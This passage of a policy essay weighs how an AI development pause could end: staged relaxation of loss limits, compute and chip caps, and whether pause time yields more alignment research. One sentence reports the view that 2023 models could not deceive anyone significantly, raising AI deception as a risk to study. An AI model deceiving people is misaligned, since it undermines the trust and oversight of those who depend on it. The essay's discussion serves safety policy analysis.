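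Developers could avoid the large step by relaxing the limit in small stages. With the same floor, moving the limit from 0.70 to 0.69 allows about 1.8 times as much effective compute, close to a normal quarterly step. The progress accumulated during the year would then be released in about four stages. A company wouldn't always need a new run for each stage, since it could continue training from a saved checkpoint.

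The stages would need a minimum length, because a company with a large overhang could otherwise go through them quickly. If each took 90 days, customers would see roughly the old pace of progress. But chips and algorithms would also keep improving at the old pace, so the overhang would never shrink. The company would stay about a year behind what it could build, and a very large step would remain possible if anyone broke the agreement. Stages therefore make an orderly exit from a halt safer, but they do little to limit the jump if the halt suddenly collapses.

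A limit on the growth of compute reduces the overhang itself. In the table, a halt without new chips leads to at most a threefold step, or 1.7-fold if algorithms slow down too, which is smaller than an ordinary quarterly step. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes a related proposal from *Governance of superintelligence*, in which OpenAI's leaders raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. One commenter on the essay thinks hardware would be easier to coordinate than software, because chip making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

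Such a limit would have to cover chips as well as the size of individual runs. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, a cap on run size could barely slow progress, because the developer could use its other chips for experiments. Limiting chips would also reduce the number of customers a developer could serve, which makes it a much more expensive policy than a limit on loss.

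A halt might be worthwhile even if it leads to a larger step, provided people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are very useful for this research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

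Another commenter on the essay estimates that a pause gains six months at the current level of AI and loses three months at a later, more advanced level, so it is worthwhile if a month of safety work now achieves more than half as much as a month later. The commenter who favoured coordinating hardware guesses that a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much to alignment researchers as a month before it. By that guess, the pause would lose more safety work than it gains if takeoff hasn't begun. But Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors suggests that takeoff has begun, in which case each month gained now may be worth nearly as much as a month lost later, which would make the pause worthwhile.
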